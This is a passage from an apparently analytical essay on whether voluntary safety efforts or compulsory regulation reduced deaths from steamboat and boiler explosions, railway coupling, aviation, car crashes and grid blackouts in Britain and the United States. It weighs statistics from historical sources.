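As a useful check, the economists moved the date of the law to other years in their analysis. Dates of 1848 and 1850 gave no significant drop, while 1854 and 1856 gave significant drops that were weaker than the one for the true date. If the spread of the doctor pump or of scientific knowledge had been enough alone, an earlier drop would have been more likely, though a gradual improvement might not show up in this test. A better test, which the draft doesn't attempt, would compare passenger steamers with the freight boats, ferries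 and tugs that Congress left under the 1838 rules.

Steamboats became much safer per mile before regulation was effective, which gives defenders of self-governance a fair point. Craftsmen gradually improved the boilers, and ownership became more concentrated, which gave each owner more reason to supervise the crew. But owners always faced some outside pressure, because victims could sue, several states had passed safety laws (mostly ineffective), and Congress had been considering federal ones since 1824.

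A stronger version of the sceptical case holds that owners had every reason to prevent explosions but didn't know how. *Not Originally Intended*, a review in the Claremont Review of Books of a later book by Mashaw, takes this view and argues that the government's useful contribution was research. The Franklin Institute's work partly supports this. However, much of the research reached the boats through the law, because Bache's team also gave Congress a draft bill that, according to Mashaw, contained all the technical rules Congress enacted in 1852.

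Some engineers did not want the safety information available to them. In December 1850 the *Knoxville* blew up at a New Orleans wharf. The captain of a nearby boat wrote that the *Knoxville*'s engineer had turned down a pamphlet on explosions that same day, saying he understood his business. The 1852 Act let inspectors refuse a licence to an engineer like him.

Defenders of regulation can claim a large reduction beyond the existing trend, but only for a law backed by real inspection, and the advantage may not have been permanent. If the projected trend had continued, unregulated boats would have matched the regulated rate of 1853 by about 1864, eleven years later.

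## Stationary boilers in Britain and the United States

Congress assigned salaried federal inspectors to steamboats in 1852. Parliament didn't require inspections of boilers in British factories until 1901, but by then yearly deaths from boiler explosions had fallen by more than half from their peak. British factory boilers may therefore be one of the best examples of a dangerous machine that became safe without outside regulation.

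A stationary boiler stands on land and produces steam for an engine, a building or an industrial process. Eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked above 10 pounds per square inch and rarely burst. Manufacturers then adopted pressures above 30 pounds, and many left the boilers to people who didn't understand them. *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (Bartrip, 1980) describes attendants putting bricks on safety valves to raise the pressure. One factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers with four storeys of workers overhead.

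| Period | Explosions a year | Deaths a year | Deaths per explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1840s | 10 | 21 | 2.0 |
| 1850s | 25 | 49 | 2.0 |
| 1860s | 48 | 71 | 1.5 |
| 1878–81 | 43 | 51 | 1.2 |
| 1882–90 | 54 | 29 | 0.5 |
| 1890–1902 | 80 | 30 | 0.4 |
| 1902–14 | 78 | 21 | 0.3 |

The first four rows come from Bartrip, who gives 209 deaths in the 1840s, 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. The rest come from the official annual count for 1882 to 1914, as set out in Moggridge's *Report to Board of Trade*. The early figures are almost certainly too low. Better recording and the spread of steam power explain part of the rise up to 1870, but Bartrip found that deaths also grew faster than the horsepower of stationary engines.

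Boiler safety in Britain improved after 1870, and even in the worst decade, the 1860s, the risk looks tolerable if every victim is counted as a boiler attendant. Britain had at least 100,000 boilers by 1870. With one attendant per boiler, the yearly risk of death would have been about 1 in 1,400, below the limit of 1 in 1,000 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) later set for workers. But many of the victims were bystanders, including eight children crushed to death when a boiler at a bobbin factory burst beside a school playground.

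### A private inspectorate in Manchester

William Fairbairn, a Manchester engineer who designed boilers, often gave expert evidence at inquests after explosions. He became convinced that the explosions had ordinary mechanical causes, which regular inspection would usually reveal in time. In 1851 he thought local or central government might oversee inspection, but by 1853 he wanted manufacturers to do it themselves. He and his allies sent out 635 invitations, and in January 1855 they founded what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association, with 271 members.

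Firms within 35 miles of Manchester paid £2 to join the association and 30 shillings a year per boiler. An inspector examined each boiler and wrote a report, but under the rules he only gave advice, and the owner decided what to do and remained responsible. Fairbairn's main stated aim was safety, but he also wanted to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". Bartrip doubts that a law imposing inspection was close. Lancashire mill owners were already quarrelling with factory inspectors over the fencing of machinery, and they probably exaggerated the threat of government inspection.

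The association at first refused to insure anyone because its committee believed that insurance encouraged carelessness, which it wanted to see "punished rather than rewarded". This was the moral hazard argument again. But the association lost nothing if a boiler it had approved burst, so some steam users saw little reason to trust its inspectors. From 1859 new companies in Manchester sold inspection and insurance together and took much of the association's business. In 1864 the association gave in and offered a guarantee that was effectively insurance. According to the biography of Fairbairn on Electric Scotland, the guarantee covered up to £300 of damage per boiler and was mainly meant to prove that the inspections were honest.

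Competition therefore gave the inspectors a financial reason to judge boilers correctly, though often a small one. Many owners bought a token policy of perhaps £100 to get a cheap inspection, and the insurer, with so little to lose, sometimes didn't inspect. Neither the guarantee nor the usual policy covered deaths and injuries among workers and neighbours.

Fairbairn also wanted the association to pay for research, but his more practical colleagues removed this from the programme. He turned to two scientific bodies, the Royal Society and the British Association, which agreed to fund the work. His experiments showed that the longer a boiler's internal fire-tubes are, the more easily they collapse. Two stiff iron rings could make a 24-foot tube behave like three 8-foot ones. Any boiler-maker could copy this cheap remedy, which may be why no group of paying members wanted to fund the research.

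### Keeping Parliament out

Whenever Parliament showed interest in boilers, the private inspectors responded. In 1864 Fairbairn proposed that the government investigate every explosion and publish the findings. He also offered the association as inspector in return for an annual grant and a fee per visit. Officials let the offer lapse. The Home Office and the Board of Trade, the ministry that handled shipping and railway accidents, each said boilers were the other's responsibility.

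In 1869 three members of Parliament introduced a bill for compulsory inspection under the Board of Trade. Directors of one boiler insurer travelled to London to lobby against the bill, and its sponsors withdrew it without a debate. A select committee studied the question in 1870 and 1871. Nine of its members represented Lancashire seats, and its chairman also served on the Manchester association's committee. The select committee rejected compulsory inspection, arguing that it would prevent too few explosions to justify compulsion and would weaken owners' sense of responsibility.

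The committee preferred to make owners pay for explosions, which the courts rarely did. Under the doctrine of common employment, injured workers could not recover damages from an employer if a fellow worker's carelessness had caused the accident. Inquest juries knew little engineering and nearly always returned a verdict of accidental death. A boiler-maker told the committee that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". The committee wanted to abolish common employment for boiler accidents and make the owner of a burst boiler prove that he could not have prevented the explosion. Bills to enact its main proposals failed in 1871 and 1872.

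In the 1870s, British boiler owners faced weak liability, amateurish inquests and a threat of legislation that their own representatives were good at deflecting. Few industries have faced less outside pressure. Bartrip concludes that private inspection almost certainly delayed public inspection, and it could do so because it offered a real service.

### How inspected boilers performed

Hansard's *Boiler Explosions Resolution*, the record of a Commons debate from the late 1870s, contains the best figures. Thomas Burt, a miners' leader, wanted compulsory independent inspection and examinations for enginemen. He told the House that no one had died in 25 years from the explosion of a boiler under the Manchester association's inspection. Another member, Joseph Cowen, said that none of the roughly 3,000 boilers in its care had exploded in 14 years. At the national rate of about one explosion a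 year per 2,000 boilers, there would have been about 20. Chance can't explain a gap that large. But Cowen also limited the claim to boilers whose owners had followed the inspectors' advice, which leaves out the owners most likely to have trouble.

Later evidence for the association's effectiveness is weaker than it looks. Grace's Guide's *Manchester Steam Users Association* reports that only one of the 44 explosions the association recorded in the year to 1896 involved a member's boiler. But if the association still inspected about 3,000 boilers out of 150,000 or more, average owners with the same number of boilers would also have had about one explosion.

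Burt reported that boilers insured by the National Boiler Insurance Company, a commercial insurer, had suffered six explosions in nine years. He gave the yearly rate as 1 in 7,080, though the round numbers he quoted work out nearer 1 in 6,000. The company's inspectors had pointed out defects before five of the six explosions. The only serious explosion happened after an owner ignored strong advice to repair the boiler.

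Private inspectors were evidently good at finding faults, but they had no power to make owners correct them. The National's chairman told the select committee that his company could only refuse to renew the insurance, and that some boilers it had rejected stayed in use, sometimes with disastrous results. Many clients would not stop production for a proper internal examination. A weaver described an owner who had put a heavy weight on the safety valve of a repaired boiler so that it could drive extra looms. The boiler had once burst at 60 pounds, and when the pressure reached 90 the workers moved to the far end of the factory.

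Coverage was an even greater limitation. The National's chief engineer, Henry Hiller, estimated that fewer than 20,000 boilers had independent inspection in 1870, less than a fifth of even the lowest estimate of the total. Suppose a fifth of all boilers were inspected and exploded at the National's rate of 1 in 7,080. For the national average to be 1 in 2,000, the rest must have exploded at about 1 in 1,700, more than four times as often. If inspection caused that whole difference, it reduced the national total of explosions by only about 15 per cent.

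Inspection probably didn't cause the whole difference. A witness told the select committee that the firms paying for inspection were the ones that kept their boilers in good order anyway. In the Commons debate, Alexander Staveley Hill, who opposed compulsory inspection, pointed out that the one society with a relevant record claimed at most to have halved explosions.

A halving fits what engineers knew about causes. Marten, in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, listed 1,046 explosions up to 1866, including many on ships, and could assign a cause to 649. About 60 per cent of these came from corrosion, bad construction or collapsing tubes, faults that an inspector might find before an explosion. Nearly all the others came from excess pressure or lack of water, which often depended on the attendant's conduct between inspections. Marten, who worked for an inspection company, thought many of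 the recorded causes were wrong. Still, his list supports the case made by the trade unions, which from 1875 asked Parliament to examine and license the people in charge of boilers. The unions claimed that employers resisted because licensed men would cost more.

### Other reasons for the fall in deaths

Private inspection can hardly explain most of the 60 per cent fall in deaths after the 1860s. Even if inspection were the only reason insured boilers had a better record, private inspectors would have had to reach more than four boilers in five to produce a fall that large. In the late 1870s the National and the Manchester association together inspected about 10,000 of the country's more than 100,000 boilers, though other insurers inspected boilers too.

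Bartrip lists several rival causes. Boiler-makers started bracing the flat ends of boilers in the 1850s, began replacing wrought iron with stronger mild steel in 1865, and took up drilling and machine riveting in the 1870s. Managers and attendants may have become more careful, and better medical care may have saved some of the injured. These changes are hard to separate from inspection, because an insurer's engineers could press owners to buy better boilers.

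Two later laws may have helped. The Employers' Liability Act of 1880 let workers claim for more injuries caused by an employer's negligence. The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 made owners report explosions to the Board of Trade, which could hold an inquiry. Hugh Mason, the Manchester association's president, introduced the 1882 bill, which suited his members because it required neither inspection nor licences. The unions also backed it because they expected official inquiries to establish who had been negligent, so that injured workers could use the findings in claims under the 1880 Act.

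Neither law can have started a decline that began around 1870, but either could have had an effect later. Deaths averaged 51 a year in 1878–81 and 31 in 1882–85, although the number of explosions hardly changed. Part of that drop is due to 1880, when explosions killed 71 people. Without that year, the earlier average is 44. The inquiries had some force, at least in later years. Moggridge reports that in 1913–14 the Board held four formal investigations, and in three of them the courts blamed individuals and ordered them to pay costs.

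### Was the explosion rate still one in 2,000?

Hansard records a much less encouraging figure from June 1895, when James Bryce, the President of the Board of Trade, told the Commons that about one boiler in 2,000 exploded each year, the same proportion as in 1871. If he was right, a generation of private inspection and better boilers had not measurably reduced the rate of explosions. But Bryce used the figure to explain why he was in no hurry to make inspection compulsory.

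He admitted to having "no certain information" about the number of boilers and assumed there were between 150,000 and 200,000, a range that overlaps the estimates from 1870. His number of explosions came from an official count whose coverage had changed. The 1882 Act defined a boiler broadly, and an Act of 1890 added domestic boilers and those on ships and in mines.

By 1913–14, only 29 of the 68 recorded explosions involved ordinary types of boiler, and just three of those involved the flue boilers common in factories. Most of the others happened in steam pipes, bakers' ovens, drying cylinders and heated pans, and one happened in a hot-closet for keeping food warm.

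The Manchester association's count helps to measure the change. In the early 1880s the association counted about 39 explosions a year, and the official total was about 43. The association recorded 44 for the year to 1896, while the official total for 1895–96 was 79. Dividing the association's 44 by Bryce's estimate of the number of boilers gives an annual rate of between 1 explosion per 3,400 boilers and 1 per 4,500, about half the rate he gave.

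Wider reporting therefore seems to explain most of the puzzle, though the change in the law was not the only reason for it. The official count rose from 37 in 1886–87 to 77 in 1889–90, before the 1890 Act could have had much effect. Owners may have become more used to reporting small failures. Deaths are a better guide because they are harder to overlook than a burst pipe, and they show that boilers had become less deadly, but that the improvement slowed. Yearly deaths stayed close to 30 from 1882 to 1902, and whether each boiler became safer in that time depends on how many boilers Britain added, which nobody knew.

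### What the 1901 Act required

By 1900 enough members of Parliament were dissatisfied to reopen the question, and the Commons appointed a committee to consider a law on "systematic and regular inspection and certification" (Hansard, 1900). The government's factory bill the following year included a clause on the periodic examination of steam boilers, which one speaker welcomed as new and useful (Hansard, 1901).

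The resulting Factory and Workshop Act required a competent person to examine each factory boiler thoroughly at least once every 14 months. Each boiler also needed a proper safety valve, steam gauge and water gauge. The examiner could come from one of the existing insurers or associations, and the owner kept the report in the factory's register. Parliament thus made the Manchester idea compulsory without creating a state boiler inspectorate, and the private inspectors stayed in business.

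Deaths averaged 30 a year in the twelve years before mid-1902 and 21 in the twelve years after, a fall of nearly 30 per cent. The average had barely moved for two decades, so the timing suggests that the Act may have helped. The economic model also predicts some benefit, because inspection became compulsory for owners who had never paid for it. But the official figures include ships and other equipment outside the Act, which obscures its effect, and they don't show how many of the dead worked in factories. Deaths also returned to about their earlier level in 1911–12 and 1912–13, when explosions killed 30 and 31 people. Inspection could not prevent every failure. Of the 68 failures in 1913–14, 29 involved equipment under some form of inspection, and in 14 of those the material of the boiler was not at fault.

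### American insurers

Private inspectors in the United States had a financial stake in boiler safety from the start. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in 1866, copied the English insurers rather than Fairbairn's original association. Fitch describes its pricing in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper from about 1916. The yearly premium was between 1 and 1.5 per cent of the sum insured, with a minimum of $30. A factory with two boilers and $4,000 of cover paid $40 at a pressure of 80 pounds, and more at higher pressures.

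Inspection took about half of the premium income and was the largest single expense. Fitch warned other insurers that saving money on it would cost them far more in claims. In 1915 inspectors found 178,992 defects, including more than 3,000 overloaded or faulty safety valves, and judged 22,077 of the defects dangerous. Average premium rates had meanwhile fallen below 1 per cent. The fall might reflect fewer losses per dollar insured, but by then 13 companies were competing for the business, which would also have lowered prices.

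Hartford also tried to count every explosion in the country. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported its figures for 1880, when 170 boilers exploded and killed 259 people. Sawmills and other woodworking plants had 47 of the explosions, which Fitch blamed on those firms' poor care of their boilers. The inspectors found 22,077 dangerous defects, and many of the defective boilers might well have exploded. But neither source gives the number of boilers at risk, insured or uninsured, so nobody can calculate how much safer an insured boiler was. The British figures have faults, but they are better evidence on insurance than anything in the American record.

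### The 1905 comparison

In *High-pressure steam engines and computer software*, the computer scientist Nancy Leveson (1994) used the history of steam boilers as a warning for her own field, software safety. She compared 14 British deaths from boiler explosions in 1905 with 383 American ones, and attributed the difference to high standards that Britain enforced.

The British number matches the official count for 1904–05, an unusually good year. The average over the surrounding decade was 22 deaths. The American year was unusually bad, because a boiler explosion in March destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Leaving out Brockton and using the British average reduces the ratio from 27 to 1 to about 15 to 1. The United States also had about twice as many people, so its death rate per person was seven or eight times Britain's. Deaths per boiler would be a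 better comparison, but neither country had a reliable count of boilers. The American figure probably also includes railway locomotives, as Hartford's did in 1880, while Britain dealt with most of its locomotives under separate law.

A large difference remains, and enforcement explains little of it. By 1905, Britain had required regular examinations of factory boilers for only about three years, and the law left boiler design to the maker. Around 1880, before Britain had compulsory boiler inspections or official inquiries, Americans were already dying in boiler explosions at three or four times the British rate per head. Fitch blamed a national habit of "hustle" and the speed of American industrial growth, but he could not test either explanation.

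### From Brockton to a national code

The Brockton boiler failed along a lap joint, where the edge of one curved plate overlaps the next. A shell joined this way is not quite round, so it flexes as the pressure rises and falls. *Lap Joint Explosions*, an engineering paper on similar failures, calls this movement "breathing" and describes how cracks and grooves grow where it strains the metal most. The overlap can hide such a crack from an inspector, so better inspection alone might not have saved the factory. A rule against using that joint in high-pressure boilers would have removed the cause.

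The Brockton disaster caused a public outcry, and Massachusetts brought in legally binding rules for boilers. Design World, a trade magazine, dates the rules to 1908 and reports that the industry resisted them. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a professional body, had published a code for testing boilers in 1884, long before the disaster, and in 1914 it produced a full code for building boilers. Manufacturers could ignore the 1914 code until a state or city made it law, and states adopted it one at a time.

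States adopted the code at different times, which should have allowed an excellent test comparing explosions per boiler in states with and without it. Neither Fitch nor Design World gives those figures, so the code's reputation for ending the age of boiler explosions rests mostly on their later rarity. Better steel, insurance and the spread of electric motors could all have contributed. Railway locomotives, which came under different rules, were mostly uninsured and had long had a very bad record. Fitch, with only a year or two of figures, noticed that locomotive explosions became less common after the federal government began to control how companies designed, built and inspected the boilers.

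## What changed when voluntary standards became compulsory: railways, aircraft, cars and power grids

There is little evidence of what compulsion added to the boiler code, but American railways, aircraft, cars and power grids can each be compared before and after Congress made safety rules compulsory. The date of the change is known in each case, and every industry except aviation had already written substantial rules of its own.

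Such comparisons can provide an estimate of what compulsion added, but not of what a longer voluntary period would have achieved. The date of a law is also an imprecise dividing line between the voluntary and compulsory periods, because firms often start to comply when a law seems likely and often win extensions after it passes.

### Railway couplers

American railways used to join freight cars with a link and a pin. As two cars rolled together, a trainman stood between them, guided an iron link into the opposite socket, pulled his hand away before the buffers met, and dropped in the pin. Americans called the device the "man killer", according to the International Labour Office's 1920s statistical study, *Automatic Couplings and the Safety of Railway Workers*. McChord (1913), a member of the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railway regulator, reported in *Prevention of Railroad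 Accidents* that coupling accidents killed 433 railway employees and injured 11,277 in 1893.

Eli Janney, a dry-goods clerk in Virginia, had patented a safer coupler twenty years earlier, in 1873. It used a pair of claws that locked when they struck each other. Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World* reports that the Pennsylvania Railroad adopted it for passenger cars in 1876 but kept the link and pin on its 13,697 freight cars. Passenger cars mostly stayed on their own railway's lines, but freight cars also travelled over other companies' lines, so a railway that paid for new couplers would often see them joined to another company's old ones.

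Mixing the two could even make the work more dangerous. The Master Car Builders' Association, whose members managed the railways' rolling stock, had 42 designs to compare in its 1885 tests. According to *Car Builders Perplexed About Car Couplers*, an 1886 Scientific American report on the association's convention, a committee doubted that any railway would yet be justified in fitting an automatic coupler, because other companies would still use different ones and trainmen would be at greater risk. McChord thought state laws had made matters worse, because railways in different states adopted different types.

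In 1887 the association chose Janney's design as its standard, and the manufacturer soon waived part of the patent so that rivals could make compatible couplers. Railways now knew which coupler to buy, but the standard was voluntary. If a share s of cars had the new coupler and cars were paired at random, only s² of the pairs would have it on both cars. In a mixed pair, the trainman still had to use a link and pin.

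| Year | Cars with automatic couplers | Couplings between two such cars | Mixed couplings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 8% | under 1% | about 15% |
| 1893 | 23% | 5% | 35% |
| 1898 | 68% | 46% | 44% |
| 1910 | 99% | 99% | 1% |

The first column combines figures from McChord, *Invention & Technology* and *Use Of Air Or Train Brakes*, an engineering text. The other two columns are calculations, and they somewhat understate how common matched pairs were, because a railway's own cars often travelled together. Even so, a railway that converted its whole fleet in 1889 would have found few matching cars on other lines.

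Lawsuits gave railways little reason to install safer equipment quickly. Aldrich estimates in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* that a worker's death cost a railway perhaps $200 before the liability law of 1908. At that rate, the coupling deaths of 1893 cost the whole industry less than $90,000, plus an unknown amount for injuries. Railway lobbyists estimated that compulsory couplers and air brakes would cost $25 million to $30 million.

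*An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, usually called the Safety Appliance Act, became U.S. law in March 1893. It required cars in interstate traffic to have, from January 1898, couplers that locked on impact and that workers could release without stepping between the cars. Trains also needed enough power brakes for the driver to control their speed. Congress let the American Railway Association, an industry body, choose the standard height of the drawbar, which carries the coupler. The Interstate Commerce Commission then made that height binding. The companies missed the deadline for couplers and brakes, and the law took full effect in August 1900, after two extensions.

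These rates are yearly coupling casualties among trainmen divided by the number of trainmen employed. Both figures come from *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993), a history for the Federal Railroad Administration. The statistical year ended in June, so 1901 was the first year almost entirely under the full law.

| Years | Killed per 1,000 trainmen a year | Injured per 1,000 trainmen a year |
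|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 1.7 | 49 |
| 1894–96 | 1.1 | 38 |
| 1897–99 | 1.0 | 29 |
| 1900 | 1.0 | 20 |
| 1901–02 | 0.7 | 11 |
| 1903–08 | 0.9 | 12 |

The usual comparison starts from 1893, which exaggerates the law's effect. Coupling deaths fell by 42 per cent the following year, long before most cars had new couplers. A depression had begun, and lighter traffic probably meant less shunting and fewer inexperienced recruits. Between 1894–96 and 1903–08, the death rate fell by only about a fifth, though injuries fell by two-thirds. The best evidence that the law worked is that injuries fell by 60 per cent between 1899 and 1901, just as the last extension ran out and the final mixed couplings disappeared.

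By Aldrich's rates, deaths from coupling and braking, the two dangers the Act addressed, fell from 3.6 per 1,000 trainmen in 1895 to 2.8 in 1901, while deaths from all other causes rose from 2.8 to 4.5. Railway work in general was becoming more dangerous as traffic recovered, which makes the modest fall in coupling and braking deaths look more impressive. The comparison uses only two single years, though, and 1895 was a quiet one.

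The best rival explanation is that the new equipment paid for itself. Automatic couplers and air brakes allowed longer and heavier trains, and Aldrich notes that railways began to install them after 1888, five years before the Act. Between 1889 and 1893, the share of cars with automatic couplers rose by about four percentage points a year. At that pace, all cars would have had them by around 1913 without the Act. The railways might have finished sooner, because each conversion made the next one more worthwhile. But some early conversions may have been a response to state laws and the campaign in Congress.

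Compulsion came with other changes. The Act provided that a worker hurt by an unlawful car had not accepted the risk merely by staying in the job, which removed one of the employers' main defences in court. From 1899 the ICC sent inspectors to examine cars, and the share they found defective fell from 31 per cent in 1904 to 4 per cent in 1911. The injury figures can't separate the effects of compulsion, liability and inspection.

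Britain's record suggests that automatic couplers were not the only way to reduce coupling deaths. Its railways never generally adopted them, yet in 1895 coupling killed 0.83 per 1,000 British trainmen, against 1.20 per 1,000 in America. The American rate was almost as low as Britain's by 1901. The International Labour Office found that just before the First World War Britain still had by far the lowest rate of coupling deaths among the larger countries it compared. A British inspecting officer credited better lighting, discipline and above all the shunting pole, which let a man couple goods wagons without going between them. Officials at the Board of Trade had wanted to compel the railways to use automatic couplers, but the Board's inspecting officers thought company rules were enough.

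So British companies found a cheap precaution that each could adopt alone, though a regulator was watching them. American companies had chosen one that worked properly only if nearly all of them bought it. For that kind of precaution, I think engineers deserve the credit for the remedy, but compulsion was the main reason the change happened quickly.

### Aircraft makers who wanted a regulator

American aviation in the early 1920s had few safety rules for Congress to make compulsory. The Aero Club of America had issued pilots' certificates, but most people could fly without one. Downs writes in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* that the young airlines had inadequate aircraft, no liability insurance and a sceptical public. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". Downs calls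 this not quite accurate, and western steamboat owners had also asked for federal inspection in the 1850s.

The companies had a commercial reason to want a regulator. A passenger couldn't judge whether a wing was sound, and a crash by any barnstormer could frighten customers away from every airline. An official certificate might persuade them that some aircraft were safe. In 1925, Congress also began paying private companies to carry the mail, which brought in investors with much more to lose than the barnstormers. *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation*, a history by the FAA, the present regulator, describes commercial interests pushing the government for safety standards.

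The U.S. *Air Commerce Act* (1926) gave the Department of Commerce power to rate aircraft for airworthiness and to require periodic examinations. William MacCracken, a Chicago lawyer and a founder of the National Aeronautic Association, wrote much of the House bill and became the first head of the office that enforced the Act. The FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr* records that in 1927 his office issued him the first federal pilot's licence, after Orville Wright had declined it. The Act also let the department accept reports on aircraft from qualified employees of the manufacturer, an early form of the delegated certification that came under scrutiny after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

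The accident figures can't show how much the Act helped, because there is no comparable national series for the years before it. The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Safety* puts the rate in 1928 and 1929 at about one accident per million miles flown, with 24 fatal accidents in 1929. *Time* reported that, by the government's figures for the second half of 1929, someone who flew 10,000 miles a year could expect to be killed in the 106th year on scheduled services, but in the 37th on other flights. Stricter oversight of airlines might explain the difference, but better pilots, larger aircraft and regular routes might explain it just as well.

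Time's *Science* gives a later series for the airlines.

| Year | Million passenger-miles per passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1933 | 22 |
| 1934 | 11 |
| 1935 | 21 |
| 1936 | 10 |
| 1937 | 12 |
| 1938 | 22 |
| 1939 | 82 |

Federal regulation had been in force for more than a decade by 1938, but the airlines were no safer by this measure than in 1933. The figure jumped in 1939, the year after a new law moved civil aviation to a separate authority. One year is too little evidence to credit that law. Only nine passengers died in 1939, and a second crash as deadly as that year's worst, which killed seven, would have cut the figure from 82 million to about 46 million.

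Technology is the main alternative explanation for any improvement. Downs describes lighter engines, all-metal aircraft and the gradual disappearance of surplus wartime planes, all of which had begun before the Act. The government also supplied weather reports, maps and lit airways, so the Act's effect came partly from public services.

Manufacturers had wanted a regulator who would make flying look safe, but a few years later, when aircraft were hard to sell, they petitioned the department to loosen safety rules that put off customers. Time's *Aeronautics* reports that they wanted students, who were likely buyers, to be able to take lessons without a permit or a medical examination.

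### Car safety and Peltzman's critique

Long before 1966, the Society of Automotive Engineers, a professional body, published voluntary standards for parts such as brakes and lamps, and car makers followed the ones that suited them. Ford promoted padded dashboards and optional seat belts on its 1956 models but lost ground to Chevrolet that year, and much of the industry concluded that safety did not sell. Front lap belts became standard in American cars with the 1964 models, but by then some states had begun to require them.

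The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 required federal officials to base their first standards on existing ones. The officials drew on the engineers' recommended practices and on the government's specifications for the cars it bought. Most of the first standards took effect in January 1968. They covered parts such as seat belts, brakes, door latches and steering columns designed to collapse in a crash so that they wouldn't impale the driver. Several makers had already fitted collapsible columns to their 1967 models.

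Federal figures put road deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles at about 7.2 in 1950, 4.9 in 1961, 5.5 in 1966 and 4.3 in 1972. Whether the law appears to have made a difference depends on the starting year. The rate fell overall from 1950, but it rose from 1961 until Congress acted, then fell again.

In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman tested whether regulation had reduced highway deaths. He fitted an equation to the death rates from 1947 to 1965, using income, drinking, speed, the number of young drivers, the cost of accidents and a time trend. He then projected it forward, much as Langlois and colleagues later did for steamboats. The projection was close to the actual death rate after 1966, and Peltzman concluded that regulation had not lowered it.

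He accepted that the devices worked in a crash. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without them. His explanation was that people who felt better protected drove less carefully, and that some buyers would have chosen safer cars anyway. Deaths among car occupants were below his projection, while deaths among pedestrians and others outside cars were above it.

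For drivers alone to cancel the whole benefit, they would have had to cause about 20 per cent more deadly crashes. That seems unlikely, since most left their belts unfastened and had probably never noticed their steering columns. Leon Robertson, an epidemiologist, objected in 1977 that Peltzman had counted motorcyclists among the people outside cars, at a time when many more Americans were buying motorcycles. In 1981 Robertson compared cars built before and after the standards, and estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths between 1975 and 1978. A weakness of this comparison is that old cars tend to have riskier drivers and worse maintenance.

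Later economists supported only a weaker version of Peltzman's idea. In 1984 Robert Crandall and John Graham found signs that drivers had offset part of the safety gain, but estimated that regulation had saved many lives on balance. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied state laws requiring seat belt use, which took effect on many different dates and so allowed comparisons. They found that the laws saved lives, though fewer than officials had claimed, and found no significant evidence that belted drivers endangered others.

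The largest official estimate of lives saved by car safety improvements comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which enforces the standards. Its *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015) puts the total at 613,501 between 1960 and 2012, with seat belts accounting for more than half. But that total includes equipment that makers introduced before any rule required it, so it measures the effect of the technology rather than the effect of requiring it.

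Peltzman was right that a falling death rate proves little about a law's effect, and his question about what buyers would have chosen without the law is still hard to answer. His claim that the net effect was zero has held up badly. The 1966 Act most likely put known safety devices into every new car sooner, including the cars of buyers who would not have paid extra for them.

### Power grids

On 9 November 1965 a relay on a line in Ontario tripped, and within minutes about 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States had no electricity. The utilities responded in 1968 by founding what became the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which wrote operating rules for the grid. NERC relied on peer pressure to enforce them and could not fine anyone. Utilities had good reasons to follow the rules, since a failure on one system can bring down its neighbours. But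 a utility that spent less on cutting trees near its lines kept the whole saving and shared the added risk with everyone connected to it.

By the late 1990s NERC itself was asking Congress for enforceable rules. Competition between power companies was increasing, and NERC's leaders doubted that rivals would keep cooperating voluntarily. After two large blackouts in 1996, western utilities made some rules enforceable by signing contracts that allowed penalties for breaking them. Congress considered legislation but did not pass it.

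On 14 August 2003, alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and its operators did not realise that several of their lines had sagged into overgrown trees and shut down. The failure spread until about 50 million people had lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded in 2004 that the companies involved had broken several of NERC's voluntary rules. Its first recommendation was to make reliability standards compulsory, with penalties.

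Congress made reliability standards for the power grid compulsory in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the first 83 became enforceable in June 2007. The industry still writes them. Members of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) vote on a draft, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can approve it, send it back or order NERC to address a particular problem, but can't write the standard itself. The maximum penalty was originally $1 million a day for each violation. After a 2011 blackout cut off about 2.7 million customers, mostly around San Diego, one utility agreed to a $12 million settlement, at least two-thirds of which it would spend on improving its own system.

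There is little evidence about whether compulsory standards reduced blackouts. *Large Blackouts in North America* (2009), by Paul Hines, Jay Apt and Sarosh Talukdar, found that large blackouts had not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006. Voluntary rules had not visibly improved reliability in that period, though they may have stopped a growing and more heavily used grid from getting worse. The eastern grid had no collapse on the scale of the one in 2003 between 2007 and 2025, but it had suffered only one that large in the 39 years of voluntary rules. At that rate, the chance of going 18 years without another was more than 60 per cent even without compulsory standards.

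Texas offers clearer evidence, because the power industry there kept cold-weather protection voluntary while most of its other rules were compulsory. In February 2011, power stations froze and forced blackouts, and federal and NERC staff recommended that owners protect their equipment against the cold. NERC made this a voluntary guideline. In February 2021, a longer and colder storm froze many power stations again. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and Texas officials later attributed 246 deaths to the storm. The joint federal and NERC inquiry found that 81 per cent of the outages from freezing happened at temperatures above the minimum the owners had stated for their plants.

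Ten years was enough time for owners to install insulation and heaters, and the 2011 inquiry had set out what to do, but many owners lacked a financial reason to prepare for a storm that might not come for a decade. Texas required winter preparations from late 2021, and the first national cold-weather standards followed in 2023. Grid operators got through the Arctic storms of January 2024 without ordering blackouts, but the new rules have not yet been tested by a storm as severe as the one in 2021.

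## Chemical plants inside and outside a voluntary programme

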